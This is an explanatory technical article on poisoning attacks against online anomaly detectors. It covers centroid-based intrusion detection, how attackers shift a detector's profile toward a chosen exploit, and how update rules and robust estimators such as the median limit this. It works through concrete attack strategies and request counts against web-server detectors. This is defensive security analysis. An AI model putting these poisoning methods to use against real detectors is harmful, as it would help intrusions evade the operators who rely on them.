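# Defending anomaly detectors against poisoned training data: robust centres, filtering, and their limits against targeted shifts

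## How an attacker can move a detector's idea of normal

An anomaly detector learns from examples what normal data looks like and flags whatever lies far from it. Network operators use such detectors to look for intrusions, and engineers have applied them to wireless sensor networks and jet engine vibrations. They are useful in security because they can detect new attacks, provided those attacks look sufficiently unlike ordinary traffic. A conventional scanner misses new attacks because it compares traffic with signatures, which are byte patterns from attacks that somebody has already analysed.

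Many of these detectors keep learning after installation from a network that attackers can reach. An attacker can send data that shifts the detector's profile (its learned description of normal data) until a chosen attack falls inside it. Security researchers use the term "poisoning" for adding or altering training data so that the detector learns a profile that suits the attacker.

### A centre and a radius

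The simplest profile consists of a centre and a radius. The detector turns each observation into a point, takes the mean of its n training points as the centre c, and flags any new point x whose distance from c exceeds the radius r:

c = (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ) / n, with an alarm if ‖x − c‖ > r

Kloft and Laskov (2012), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, worked out how to attack this detector and how to protect it, using web traffic as their test case. They represented each web request as a point in a space with one dimension for every possible run of three consecutive bytes. This space has 256³, or about 16.8 million, dimensions, nearly all of them zero for any single request. They then scaled all requests to the same length in this space, because large differences in request size otherwise made the detector inaccurate.

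A smaller radius raises the false positive rate, which is the share of normal points that the detector flags, and lowers the false negative rate, which is the share of attacks that it misses. Kloft and Laskov chose a radius that left one normal request in 1,000 outside, and then kept it fixed. Operators usually tune the radius by hand after looking at the alarms. If it adjusted itself to the data, the attacker would have a second thing to poison.

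A sphere describes normal behaviour only crudely. A detector defined by a centre and radius can fit much more complicated shapes if it uses kernel functions, which compute distances as if the data had first been mapped into a higher-dimensional space. Kloft and Laskov's mathematical results also apply to these detectors.

### Why the detector must keep learning

Normal behaviour changes with circumstances. Network traffic varies with the time of day, and the calls that programs make to an operating system depend on which applications are running. A profile from last month will flag legitimate new behaviour this month. Designers recognised this early. *IDES* (Lunt, Jagannathan and colleagues, 1988) describes a system at the research institute SRI International that learned over time how a computer's users and remote hosts behaved, and detected departures from those patterns.

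A detector that keeps up with change usually computes its profile from a window, the set of recent points that currently count. When a new point enters, an old one leaves, and an update rule decides which. For a window of n points the exchange moves the centre by a small step:

new centre = old centre + (new point − departing point) / n

The detector adds a point to its training window only if it has just accepted that point as normal. This keeps out extreme values but not points barely inside the boundary, which nobody checks by hand. An outsider normally cannot edit or delete what a server has stored, but anyone who can send the server a request can add to it. Kloft and Laskov describe this as having "append" permission without "write" permission.

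Suppose a detector looks only at the length of a request. Its window holds ten requests with a mean of 500 bytes and its radius is 100, so it accepts anything from 400 to 600 bytes. An attacker who wants to get a 650-byte request through first sends a harmless one of 600 bytes, the longest the detector will accept. If it replaces an old request of exactly average length, the mean rises by 100/10 to 510, and the upper limit rises to 610. The attacker then sends requests of 610, 620, 630 and 640 bytes. After these five requests, none of which raises an alarm, the mean is 550 and the limit is 650, so the detector accepts the attack request.

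With many features, the attacker likewise draws a line from the centre to the attack point and places each new point where that line crosses the boundary. Kloft and Laskov proved that no other point the detector accepts moves the centre further in a single step, provided that the point the detector drops does not depend on where the new one lands.

### Poisoning and its neighbours

Attackers have other ways to defeat a detector, and a defence against one may not stop another. In evasion, the attacker leaves the training data alone and disguises the attack, as when a spammer writes "V1@gra" to get past a filter. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, distinguishes the two by timing in its taxonomy of attacks: poisoning happens while a system is training, evasion once it is in use. Evasion exploits gaps that the profile already has, and the disguise can make the attack less effective, since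 a garbled advertisement sells less. Poisoning creates a new gap, so the original attack can get through without a disguise.

Attackers may want false negatives, so that an intrusion goes unnoticed, or enough false positives to block legitimate traffic or make the operator switch the detector off. Nelson's (2010) doctoral thesis, *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*, demonstrated a false-positive attack on the spam filter SpamBayes. The attack emails contained a large vocabulary of ordinary words, and after training on them as spam, the filter began to classify legitimate mail as spam too. Adding 101 attack messages to an initial training set of 10,000 made the filter unusable.

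An attacker's aim can also be narrow or broad. In *The security of machine learning*, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010) give the example of a spammer who wants to deliver one sales pitch, "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" The spammer first sends the innocent-looking message "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" A filter that looks only at individual words cannot tell the two apart, so if it learns the innocent message as good mail, it will let the pitch through. A spammer who needs to get just one of hundreds of variants through has a broader aim and an easier task.

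A targeted shift is a form of poisoning that moves the detector's profile of normal data towards one chosen attack point so that the detector accepts that point. It is hard to notice from summary statistics because the attacker isn't trying to cause general damage, and the detector can still handle nearly all other traffic correctly.

### What the attacker knows

Kloft and Laskov assume the attacker knows the detection method, the training data and the exact position of the centre throughout the attack. This is plausible because an attacker who can monitor traffic on its way to a server sees roughly the same requests that the detector learns from, and can compute nearly the same centre.

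The assumption also follows Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule accepted by cryptographers that dates from 1883. It holds that a system's security should not depend on keeping its workings secret, because a single leak would then undo it. Barreno and colleagues would rather defenders err by overestimating the attacker than by underestimating them. NIST likewise justifies studying attackers with full knowledge as a way to test systems and defences against the worst case.

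Kloft and Laskov overestimate the attacker in another way. They assume the attacker can place a point anywhere within the radius, but many such points correspond to no valid web request, and finding the request closest to a given point is computationally hard. In their practical attack, they got around this by stitching together pieces of real requests. The stitched content can go in a part of the request that the server ignores, so it causes no error.

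Nelson warns that assuming an attacker without limits reveals little about how a system would fare against real ones, and can make learning from data look more hopeless than it is. In the usual threat model, the attacker therefore has full knowledge but limited powers. The detector starts from a clean profile, and the attacker can add points but cannot change or remove existing ones or alter the radius. In the more realistic versions, honest users also keep sending data. This last restriction matters most, because if an attacker supplied all the training data, it is hard to see what a detector could usefully learn.

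### Measuring the attack

The margin is how far the attack point lies outside the radius before poisoning, measured in radii. In the toy case, the 650-byte request lies 50 bytes beyond the limit and the radius is 100 bytes, so the margin is 0.5.

Displacement is how far the centre has moved towards the attack point, again in radii. If c₀ is the original centre, c the present one, and a the direction from c₀ to the attack point (a vector of length one), then

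displacement D = (c − c₀) · a / r

The product with a removes any sideways movement. In the toy case, the centre moved 50 bytes, which is a displacement of 0.5. An attack needs a displacement at least equal to the margin, and that is enough if the centre has moved straight towards the attack point.

The attacker's share, ν, is the fraction of incoming training data that the attacker controls. In the toy example, the attacker sent five requests in a row and nobody else sent any, so ν = 1. With ν = 0.05, one request in twenty would come from the attacker, and the other nineteen would keep pulling the centre back.

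Bias is the distance between the estimate from poisoned data and the estimate that clean data would have given. If honest traffic would have kept the mean at 500 bytes, the toy attack produced a bias of 50 bytes. Bias can differ from displacement. If honest requests had also grown longer over the same period, that growth would have added to the displacement and helped the attacker, but it would not have been bias. Bias also counts errors in every direction, including those that don't help this attacker.

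The breakdown point is the smallest share of bad data that can move an estimate without limit. Without the acceptance test, one request of a million bytes would raise the mean of ten requests by almost 100,000 bytes, and a longer request would raise it further. One bad point is still enough in a window of 1,000, so the mean's breakdown point there is 1/1,000, effectively zero. The median, or middle value, has a breakdown point of about one half. This resistance is the appeal of robust estimators, which compute a centre that a minority of bad points can move only to a limited extent. But a limited shift can be enough for an attacker, and the one in the toy example needed only 50 bytes.

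### Where the problem came from

Blaine Nelson and colleagues at Berkeley built an email virus detector that monitored outgoing mail for signs that a machine was infected. It used a novelty detector trained on normal messages, followed by a second classifier that filtered out false alarms. In tests on six viruses, it classified about 99 percent of emails correctly. Nelson later acknowledged that the group had never considered that the training data might contain malicious messages. In his 2005 master's thesis, he investigated what would happen if it did, and replaced the novelty detector with a sphere of fixed radius because the sphere was easier to analyse.

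*Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, by Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, brought the analysis to a wider audience in March 2006, along with a first taxonomy of attacks on learning systems. Their detector retrained on every point it had accepted and never discarded any, while the attacker controlled all new points. They found that the attacker's effort grows exponentially with the distance the sphere has to move. This protection came from the detector's unlimited memory, which also makes it ever slower to follow legitimate changes in the data. Kloft and Laskov studied the more practical case of a finite window, where the attacker's task is far easier.

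Theorists had already studied malicious training data. Barreno and colleagues trace the question to Michael Kearns and Ming Li, who proved that a learner cannot in general reach an error rate of 10 percent if an attacker controls more than about 9 percent of its examples. Attacks on working security software began around the same time as the sphere. NIST dates the first poisoning attacks to 2006, when they targeted programs that generate signatures for computer worms.

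### A web server and one attack request

The running example uses data from Kloft and Laskov, who recorded ten days of web traffic at Fraunhofer FIRST, a German research institute. The traffic contained 145,069 requests with an average length of 489 bytes, and they drew 2,950 of these at random as a pool of normal data. For the attacks, they used 20 exploits from Metasploit, a toolkit for testing defences, and adjusted details such as web addresses so that such details would not give the attacks away.

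They then computed a centre from 1,000 normal requests, set the radius for a false positive rate of 0.001, and measured how far outside it each exploit lay. The detector caught all the exploits, but by only 0.058 radii for the closest, an attack on ALT-N WebAdmin, and 0.179 for the farthest, an attack on the WebDAV component of Microsoft's IIS 5.0 web server. These margins depend on the traffic and on the choice of three-byte runs as features, so another site would have to measure its own.

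The running example uses rounded figures from the WebDAV case. A web server's profile is based on a window of 1,000 requests, and the attack request starts 1.18 radii from the centre, a margin of 0.18 radii. This exploit is the hardest of the 20 for the attacker, so a defence that barely stops it could still let the other 19 through. Replacing a request at the centre with one on the boundary moves the profile by a thousandth of a radius, and how fast such steps add up depends on the update rule.

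## Choosing how the profile forgets old data

The designer of a detector that keeps learning has to decide how long old observations should count. The detector can keep every point it has accepted, or only a window of fixed size. This choice affects how many points an attacker has to send. The worst case for the defender is when the attacker sends all the new data (ν = 1) and the detector updates after every accepted point. Honest traffic slows the attacker down and limits how far they can shift the profile. A later section derives this limit, but on a quiet site at night an attacker may be sending almost all the new data.

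### Where the attacker puts each point

The detector learns only from points within a distance r of its current centre c. Write such a point as x = c + b, where the step b is no longer than r. When x enters the training data, the centre moves by a small fraction w of b. Only the part of that movement along the attack direction a helps the attacker, so

gain in displacement = w (b · a) / r

Since a has length one, b · a can never exceed r, and it equals r only if b has its full length and points exactly along a. The best poison point is therefore

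x = c + r a

This is the boundary point the attacker used in the previous section. A boundary point 60 degrees off the line gains the attacker half as much.

This argument covers a single step. It extends to the whole attack if w depends only on how many points have arrived, not on where they landed, because the attacker then cannot increase the later gain by holding back now. This condition holds for a detector that never forgets and for the simplest kind of fixed window.

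### Full memory

Suppose the detector starts with n clean points and never discards any. After i poison points its centre is the mean of n + i points, so the next one has a weight of 1/(n + i + 1) and adds exactly that much to the displacement. After i points, the total is

D = 1/(n+1) + 1/(n+2) + … + 1/(n+i)

Each term 1/(n+k) is smaller than the area under the curve 1/x between n+k−1 and n+k, because the curve falls over that interval. The whole sum is therefore smaller than the area from n to n+i:

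D ≤ ln(n+i) − ln(n) = ln(1 + i/n)

Solving for i gives the number of points the attacker needs:

i ≥ n (e^D − 1)

Kloft and Laskov proved this bound in much the same way, as an alternative to the Berkeley group's original proof. The number of points the attacker needs grows exponentially with the displacement because each one adds to the mass that later points have to move.

The bound assumes an update after every point. A detector that retrains once a night is harder to move because all the points sent in one day must lie within one radius of the same centre, so the centre moves by less than one radius per night. If the attacker splits the points optimally over T nights, the number needed to move the centre D radii from its position after n initial points rises to n[(1 − D/T)^(−T) − 1]. With 1,000 initial points, moving the centre 0.18 radii in one night takes 220 poison points. Moving it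 3 radii takes about 22,600 points over 30 nights and is impossible in three nights.

### A fixed window

With a fixed window, something has to leave whenever a point enters. The rule that is easiest to analyse is average-out, which removes the current centre instead of any real point:

new centre = old centre + (x − old centre) / n

A detector using this rule needs to store only the centre. Each old observation loses a fraction 1/n of its weight at every update.

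The best poison point is again the one on the edge, for the same reason. But its weight is now always 1/n, however many points came before it. Each one adds 1/n to the displacement, so

D = i/n, and the attacker needs i = nD points

Kloft and Laskov called this result "surprisingly pessimistic", since the rule differs from full memory only in that n stays the same.

In the running example, where the margin is 0.18, the attacker needs 180 requests against the fixed window of 1,000 and about 197, or 17 more, against a detector with full memory that starts from the same 1,000. For an attack point with a margin of 3, the attacker needs 3,000 and about 19,000 requests respectively. The two laws give clearly different results only when the attacker has to send a number of points comparable to n, because ln(1 + i/n) is almost equal to i/n when i is much smaller than n. The running example uses the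 farthest of the 20 exploits, so full memory would have added less than 10 percent to the number of requests needed for any of them.

This comparison slightly understates the protection from full memory, because n is the number of requests the detector holds when the attack begins. After the ten days of recording at Fraunhofer FIRST, a detector that kept every request would have held 145,069, and an attacker would have needed about 28,600 more to cause a displacement of 0.18. With a fixed window of 145,069 requests, the attacker would have needed about 26,100. Nearly all of the protection against a nearby target comes from the amount of data in the profile, which a detector can maintain without keeping its data forever.

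Keeping all old data gives a detector little protection if it starts with few points. Lovisotto, Eberz and Martinovic (2019), in *Biometric Backdoors*, attacked face recognition systems that added every accepted photograph to the user's profile and removed none. When the attacker knew the recognition network, the attack succeeded in over 70 percent of cases with fewer than ten injection attempts. This is consistent with the exponential law, under which ten injections can move a centroid profile built from ten photographs by up to ln 2, or 0.69 radii. Ten is the number of photographs Lovisotto and colleagues used per person when they set their thresholds. They also tried giving recent photographs more weight, and expected this to make poisoning faster.

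### What full memory costs the defender

A forgetting rule that slows an attacker also slows the detector's response to legitimate change. Suppose normal traffic shifts to a new average, close enough to the old one that the detector still accepts it. With full memory and n stored requests, the centre has moved a fraction i/(n+i) of the distance after i new requests. Starting with 1,000 stored requests, it needs 9,000 new ones to get 90 percent of the way. Average-out needs about 2,300, and a window that drops its oldest request each time needs 900. With full memory, the detector with 145,069 stored requests would need 1.3 million, or about 90 days of that site's traffic, and it would adapt even more slowly to the next change.

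Recovery from an attack is slow for the same reason. Suppose an attacker stops after reaching a displacement of 0.18, and the next 1,000 requests are honest, with their mean at the original centre. A detector that drops its oldest points will have removed all the poison by then. Under average-out, 37 percent of the displacement remains, compared with 55 percent under full memory, which never removes the poison from the training data.

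Kloft and Laskov therefore found the exponential law of little practical use. Keeping all past data makes it harder for an attacker to shift the profile to distant attack points, but a detector is most likely to catch those points anyway.

### Dropping a random point or the oldest

Random-out removes a randomly chosen point from the window. The average position of such a point is the centre, so the expected displacement after i points is i/n, as under average-out. Any single attack may go somewhat faster or slower, depending on which points are removed.

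Oldest-out, which is common in practice, removes the point that has been in the window longest. *In a Streaming World, Should You Stand Still?* (Parrino, Ajenjo and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of detectors for data streams, lists five published methods that discard the oldest data first. Some other methods fill a second window alongside the one in use and then swap it in whole. If a centroid detector did this and still tested each point against the old centre, an attacker could move the centre by one radius per swap. That is the same average speed of 1/n of a radius per point, but the attacker would gain nothing until the swap.

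In their longer 2010 report, Kloft and Laskov described oldest-out as "essentially equivalent" to average-out, because in both cases the attacker knows in advance what will leave. Their conclusion that the rule is insecure is right, but their own update formula gives a faster attack. While honest points are still leaving, each departing point lies on average at the original centre, not at the centre that the attacker has already moved. The exchange therefore covers a longer distance each time:

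new D = D + (D + 1)/n, which gives D = (1 + 1/n)^i − 1

In the toy example with request lengths, five poison requests moved the mean by 50 bytes under average-out. If all ten stored requests had been 500 bytes long and the detector had dropped the oldest each time, five poison requests would have moved the mean by 61 bytes. Once the honest points are all gone, the detector starts dropping the attacker's own early points, and the displacement settles into steady growth of about 2/(n+1) per point, twice as fast as under average-out.

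For a starting set of 1,000 points, the three laws give these numbers of poison points:

| Margin (radii) | Full memory | Average-out, or random-out on average | Oldest-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.058 (closest exploit) | 60 | 58 | 56 |
| 0.18 (running example) | 197 | 180 | 166 |
| 1 | 1,718 | 1,000 | 693 |
| 3 | about 19,000 | 3,000 | about 1,670 |

For the exploits in the web data, the choice between these rules hardly matters.

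### Dropping the nearest point

Nearest-out removes the stored point closest to the new one. It looks safer because it replaces a point with a similar one, which preserves the variety in the window. If the longest request in the toy window is 590 bytes and the attacker sends one of 600, the new request replaces the 590-byte one and the mean rises by 1 byte instead of 10. The detector now accepts requests of up to 601 bytes, but if the attacker sends one of that length, it replaces their own 600-byte request and the mean rises by only 0.1 bytes. An attacker who always sends the longest request the detector will accept soon makes almost no progress.

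The earlier proof does not apply here, because the departing point now depends on where the new one lands. The attacker's best move is the exchange with the largest gap between the new point and the one it replaces, measured along the attack direction. Around every stored point xⱼ there is a region that is closer to it than to any other stored point, called its Voronoi cell, and a new point anywhere in that cell pushes out xⱼ. For each cell, the attacker looks for the location x that makes

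(x − xⱼ) · a

as large as possible while staying within both the cell and the detector's radius. The attacker then uses the cell that offers the largest gain. Standard optimisation software can solve this problem efficiently.

As the centre moves, a cell can end up entirely outside the accepted region. The stored point in that cell can then no longer be replaced, because the detector will reject any point that could replace it, and it holds the centre back from then on. The attacker has to watch for points at risk of this and replace them while it is still possible, even if another exchange would gain more at that moment.

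Kloft and Laskov could not derive a formula for how the displacement grows under this rule, so they simulated the attack. They drew a window of 100 points from a Gaussian distribution, set the radius for a false positive rate of 0.001, picked a random attack direction, and ran 500 steps of the attack. They averaged ten runs for each number of dimensions they tried, from 2 to 100. The displacement grew linearly in every case. In two dimensions, nearest-out was about as hard to move over those 500 steps as a detector with full memory. The attack's speed rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of dimensions and levelled off once there were as many dimensions as points in the window.

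*Online Anomaly Detection under Adversarial Impact* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) says that nearest-out "approaches" the insecurity of average-out when there are many dimensions, while their 2012 paper says it becomes even less secure than average-out.

A rough geometric argument explains the role of dimension. Suppose the n cells are equal balls of radius ρ that together fill the accepted ball of radius r. Volume in d dimensions grows with the d-th power of the radius, so n ρ^d ≈ r^d, and

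ρ ≈ r / n^(1/d)

One exchange moves a stored point by about ρ, and so adds roughly ρ/(nr) to the displacement. For 100 points, ρ is 10 percent of the radius r in 2 dimensions, 56 percent in 8, and 95 percent in 100. It grows because the stored points lie farther apart in higher dimensions, so a new point is farther from the nearest neighbour it can replace. This estimate leaves out the real shapes of the cells, and it doesn't cover attacks that move faster than they would under average-out, since ρ never exceeds r.

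The simulated attacker also planned only one step ahead. Kloft and Laskov did not show that this is the best strategy over a whole attack, so an attacker who plans further ahead might do better than the simulated one.

### The test on recorded web traffic

Few of the 16.8 million dimensions in the web data matter to the attacker. Kloft and Laskov proved that the attacker never needs to leave the space spanned by the stored points and the attack direction, so at most n + 1 dimensions are useful when the window holds n points. Real requests also resemble each other, and in samples of 1,000 requests, 250 dimensions captured 99 percent of the variance. According to the geometric argument, 250 dimensions should still allow an attack almost as fast as under average-out.

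They tested this on their pool of 2,950 normal requests and 69 recorded instances of the 20 exploits. Before any poisoning, the detector performed well, scoring 0.987 with three-byte runs and 0.913 with single bytes. These scores measure accuracy at false positive rates below 1 percent, on a scale where 1 is perfect, averaged over 1,000 random splits of the data. The validation and test sets never shared a type of attack, so the scores measure how well the detector recognised new types.

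The poisoning test used only nearest-out, because trivial methods can defeat the other rules. The window consisted of 250 sampled normal requests, and the radius was set for a false positive rate of 0.001. For one instance of each exploit, the attack ran until the detector accepted that instance.

All 20 attacks succeeded, after overwriting between 2 and 35 percent of the window, or 5 to about 88 requests. The displacement grew linearly, at about half the speed given by the law for average-out. Kloft and Laskov attribute the shortfall to the approximations needed to turn ideal points into valid requests, so it reflects the difficulty of the attacker's task more than any strength of the update rule. A better approximation would recover some of the lost speed, so the shortfall is not a reliable defence.

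At the same proportion, the hardest exploit would take about 350 requests against a window of 1,000. The recorded site received that many in about 35 minutes.

### How large a window, and whether to update

None of the four rules stops the attack, so the remaining choice is the size of the window, n. Kloft and Laskov suggested a large window as a compromise, because the attacker's work grows in proportion to n. With a margin of 0.18 under average-out, the attacker needs 18 requests for a window of 100 points and 360 for a window of 2,000.

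A large window can also improve accuracy. *Drift-Aware Variational Autoencoder-based Anomaly Detection with Two-level Ensembling* (2026) compares windows of 100 to 2,000 points for a neural-network detector. Window size made little difference until the data changed. After the change, the detector with 2,000 points adapted more slowly than the one with 100 but ended up more accurate. A window of 1,000 recovered considerably sooner than one of 2,000 and came second in accuracy. These experiments involved no attacker, but they suggest that slower adaptation may be the only drawback of choosing a larger window for security. How much that matters depends on how often normal behaviour changes and how many false alarms the operator can tolerate while the detector adapts.

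A defender can also stop updating the profile, so that an attacker who arrives after installation has nothing to poison. This may harm detection less than designers assume. Parrino and colleagues compared 19 methods that either never update or can run without updating against 10 that do update, on 17 collections of real data. Methods trained once on an initial batch and then frozen beat the updating ones in most settings. Their lead was smaller, but remained, on a subset of the data chosen because its patterns change over time. Forgetting may be only part of the explanation, however. Most of the updating methods score each observation separately, while many of the anomalies in the benchmark are unusual sequences, so a frozen method may win because it models time better.

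Network traffic gives some evidence on the other side. *Binary Anomaly Detection in Streaming IoT Traffic under Concept Drift* (2025) compares a frozen random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, with a version that keeps learning and drops old data when it detects a change. On one dataset, the frozen model performed well even against attacks it had not seen in training. On more varied traffic, it performed poorly after changes, while the updating version recovered from its initial drops and kept its F1 score, a combined measure of missed attacks and false alarms, well above 0.90. A defender could run the same comparison on their own site's past traffic before letting new data update the profile.

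Freezing the profile also does not protect against poison already in the initial training data. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) notes that earlier poisoning studies in that field treated online adaptation as the main point of attack, and that their results do not fully cover contamination of the data used to build the model.

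## Replacing the mean with a median or a trimmed mean

Every update rule in the previous section used the mean as the centre, and a point moves the mean in proportion to its distance from it. A defender can instead compute the centre with a robust estimator, which limits the pull of distant points. With a single feature, such as request length, we can calculate exactly how much this helps.

### Estimators of the centre and the spread

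The median is the middle value after sorting, or the average of the two middle values if the number of points is even. A trimmed mean discards a fraction α of the points at each end and averages the rest. With n points in ascending order and m = αn,

trimmed mean = (xₘ₊₁ + xₘ₊₂ + … + xₙ₋ₘ) / (n − 2m)

If α is zero, this is the ordinary mean. As α approaches one half, it becomes the median.

Suppose a window contains ten requests, nine of them honest, with lengths of 430, 470, 485, 495, 500, 505, 515, 530 and 570 bytes. The mean and median of these nine are both 500. The tenth request comes from an attacker and is 600 bytes, the most the detector will accept. The mean of all ten is 510. Trimming one request from each end removes the attacker's request and the honest 430-byte one, leaving a mean of 508.75. The median of all ten is 502.5, halfway between 500 and 505, and would be the same if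 the attacker's request were 520 bytes or a million.

The median's breakdown point is about one half, and that of a trimmed mean is α, the fraction of points trimmed from each end. If there are more bad points at one end than the trimming removes, at least one stays in the average and can move it any distance.

The usual estimate of spread, the standard deviation, breaks down as easily as the mean. A robust alternative is the median absolute deviation, or MAD, which is the median distance of the points from their own median:

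MAD = 1.4826 × median of |xᵢ − median|

Multiplying the median absolute deviation (MAD) by 1.4826 gives the standard deviation σ when the data follow a normal distribution. The MAD has a breakdown point of about one half.

*Anomaly Detection by Robust Statistics* (Rousseeuw and Hubert, 2017) gives an example with five length measurements, 6.27, 6.34, 6.25, 6.31 and 6.28, in which somebody mistypes 6.31 as 63.1. The mean jumps from 6.29 to 17.65 and the standard deviation from 0.035 to 25.41, while the median stays at 6.28 and the MAD at 0.044. The wrong value then lies only 1.79 standard deviations from the mean, so a rule that flags anything beyond 2.5 misses it. Statisticians call this masking. The same value lies 1,277.5 MADs from the median.

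### Ten percent poison in one feature

A typing error lands anywhere, but an attacker chooses where to put each point and can stay inside the radius. Suppose honest data follow a normal distribution with centre 0 and standard deviation σ, the detector accepts points within 3σ of the centre, and the attacker's share ν is 10 percent. In one round of poisoning, the detector collects a large batch of accepted points and computes a new centre from it. The attacker puts every poison point at +3σ. (The radius also excludes 0.27 percent of honest points, too few to affect the results below.)

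The honest points average 0, so the mean of the batch is

0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 3σ = 0.30σ

For the median, half the batch has to lie below the new centre b. The poison all lies above it, so honest points must make up that half. If Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z standard deviations,

(1 − ν) Φ(b/σ) = 1/2, which gives b = σ Φ⁻¹(1 / (2(1 − ν))) = 0.14σ

A mean trimmed by 10 percent at each end moves by 0.21σ, even though the trimming removes every poison point. The top tenth of the batch consists entirely of poison, but the bottom tenth consists of honest points. They are one ninth of all the honest points, namely those below −1.22σ. With φ for the height of the normal curve, the remaining eight ninths average

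σ φ(1.22) / (8/9) = 0.189σ / 0.889 = 0.21σ

Trimming only the top would undo this attack, but the defender does not know which end the poison will be on. On clean data, cutting just the top tenth would lower the centre by 0.20σ. Heavier trimming at both ends reduces the shift caused by the attack. At 25 percent per end it falls to 0.15σ, close to the median's shift.

The same calculation for other shares gives these shifts after one round:

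| Attacker's share | Mean | Mean trimmed by 10% at each end | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.15σ | 0.09σ | 0.07σ |
| 10% | 0.30σ | 0.21σ | 0.14σ |
| 20% | 0.60σ | 0.58σ | 0.32σ |
| 40% | 1.20σ | 1.31σ | 0.97σ |
| 49% | 1.47σ | 1.64σ | 2.06σ |

Once the attacker's share of the batch exceeds the trimming fraction, the trimmed mean is hardly better than the ordinary mean, and at a 40 percent share it is worse. When the share is just below one half, the median does worst of all. The radius limits how far each poison point can pull the mean, but the median moves to wherever the middle of the batch lies.

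### Breakdown point and bias

The breakdown point gives only the share of poisoned data at which an estimator's error becomes unlimited. A defender facing a smaller share needs the maximum bias, which is the largest error an attacker with that share can cause. Adrover and Ruiz (2025), in *Bias robustness of depth estimators in multivariate settings*, say that maximum bias describes an estimator's behaviour under contamination more accurately, but that statisticians usually neglect it because it is hard to derive.

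Two estimators can have the same breakdown point and very different maximum biases. The Huber estimator, a compromise between the mean and the median, treats points near the centre as the mean does, but a point beyond a threshold of kσ has no more influence than one at the threshold. Rousseeuw (2019), in *Robust Statistics Part 1*, notes that its breakdown point is 50 percent for any threshold, while its maximum bias grows with k. With 10 percent poison, the maximum bias is 0.18σ for k = 1.345 and 0.28σ for k = 2.5. The plain mean restricted to points within a 3σ radius has a maximum bias of 0.30σ, only slightly worse than the Huber estimator at k = 2.5, even though the mean has the lowest possible breakdown point and the Huber estimator has the highest.

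Collecting more data does not reduce this error. Fraiman, Yohai and Zamar (2001), in *Optimal Robust M-Estimates of Location*, simulated normal samples with 10 percent of the points at 4σ and computed 95 percent confidence intervals around the Huber estimate with k = 1.345. With 20 points per sample, 91 percent of the intervals contained the true centre. With 200 points, only 39 percent did, because the intervals had narrowed around the wrong value.

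### The error that no estimator can avoid

In the setting of the worked example, no estimator has a smaller maximum bias than the median. The proof uses two sites whose traffic an attacker can make identical.

Let b be 0.14σ. Honest traffic at site A follows a normal distribution centred on −b, and at site B one centred on +b, so the two centres are 0.28σ apart. Write f_A and f_B for the two bell curves. The attacker wants both sites to end up with the same mixture, y. Because poison can only add to honest traffic, y has to be at least (1 − ν) f_A everywhere for site A, and at least (1 − ν) f_B everywhere for site B. The lowest curve that satisfies both conditions is

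y(x) = (1 − ν) × the larger of f_A(x) and f_B(x)

This is a proper distribution if the total area under it is 1. To the right of zero, f_B is the larger curve, and the area under it there is Φ(b/σ). The left side contributes the same amount from f_A. The requirement is therefore

2(1 − ν) Φ(b/σ) = 1

This is the same equation that gave the median's bias, so b = 0.14σ satisfies it when ν is 10 percent. At site A, the attacker adds poison equal to the difference between y and (1 − ν) f_A, all of which lies to the right of zero. At site B, the poison is the mirror image, to the left of zero.

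An estimator that uses only the mixed data must give the same answer for both sites. An answer of zero or less is wrong by at least 0.14σ at site B, and an answer of zero or more is wrong by at least 0.14σ at site A. The median is never wrong by more than 0.14σ, so no such estimator can have a smaller worst-case error, however much data the defender collects. A distance test would not help either, because about 99 percent of this poison lies within 3σ of the midpoint and most of it within 2σ.

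As Fraiman and colleagues recount, Peter Huber proved in 1964 that the median has the smallest maximum bias among all estimators that move along with the data when every point shifts by the same amount. *Short course on robust statistics* (Loh, 2025) proves this with a pair of distributions like the two sites, and notes that the honest distribution only needs to be symmetric with a single peak. *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019) uses such a pair to show that an error proportional to ν is unavoidable for normal data with any number of features.

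The limit also applies to methods that look better than the median on ordinary outliers. Tukey's bisquare estimator gives distant points no weight. Rousseeuw gives an example of ten incomes on a logarithmic scale, one of them enormous. Including the outlier raises the mean from 9.97 to 10.49 and the median from 9.96 to 9.98, while the bisquare estimate stays at 9.96. An attacker who knows the method would place the poisoned points closer to the centre, where they still have weight.

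The proof assumes that the attacker can add points but not remove any. *Finite-sample properties of the trimmed mean* (2025) describes a stronger attacker, now standard in much of the theoretical literature, who inspects the honest sample and replaces a fraction of it. Replacing the lowest 10 percent of honest points with high ones would move the median by 0.25σ. An attacker who can only send requests to a server cannot do this, so 0.14σ is the more relevant figure here.

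The second assumption is that the estimator has no other information. A detector that stores yesterday's centre could rule out site B if honest traffic were known never to move by 0.28σ in a day. It would then also fail to follow an honest change of that size, the same drawback as a long memory.

### What the median costs the attacker

For the running example, suppose the WebDAV exploit has the same margin of 0.18 radii in this one-feature detector. With a radius of 3σ, the attacker has to move the centre by 0.54σ. Solving the median's equation for ν gives

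ν = 1 − 1 / (2Φ(0.54)) = 0.29

The attacker therefore needs about 29 percent of the data to defeat the median. Against the mean, 18 percent is enough in a single round, and about 15 percent is enough if the attacker repeats the attack and places each batch at the new boundary (a later section derives this figure). Repeating the attack barely helps against the median, because the median depends on how many poison points lie above it, not how far away they are.

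The site in Kloft and Laskov's recording received about ten requests a minute. To make up 15 percent of the traffic, an attacker would have to send just under two requests a minute, and to make up 29 percent, about four. If the attacker is the only sender and the detector drops its oldest points, replacing the mean with the median raises the number of requests needed for a window of 1,000 from 166 to about 290. For the closest exploit, with a margin of 0.058 radii, the share of traffic needed rises from about 5.5 to 12 percent. The median roughly doubles the traffic these attacks require, but an attacker can still reach the targets.

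The median's advantage depends on the radius. When ν is small, one round moves the mean by ν times the radius and the median by about 1.25νσ. The mean therefore moves about 2.4 times as far with a radius of 3σ, but only 1.6 times as far with a radius of 2σ. These figures are for one feature. If a detector takes the median of each feature separately, the errors can add up. *Attacking Byzantine Robust Aggregation in High Dimensions* (Choudhary, Kolluri and Saxena, 2023) lists worst-case bounds for such methods that grow with the square root of the number of features.

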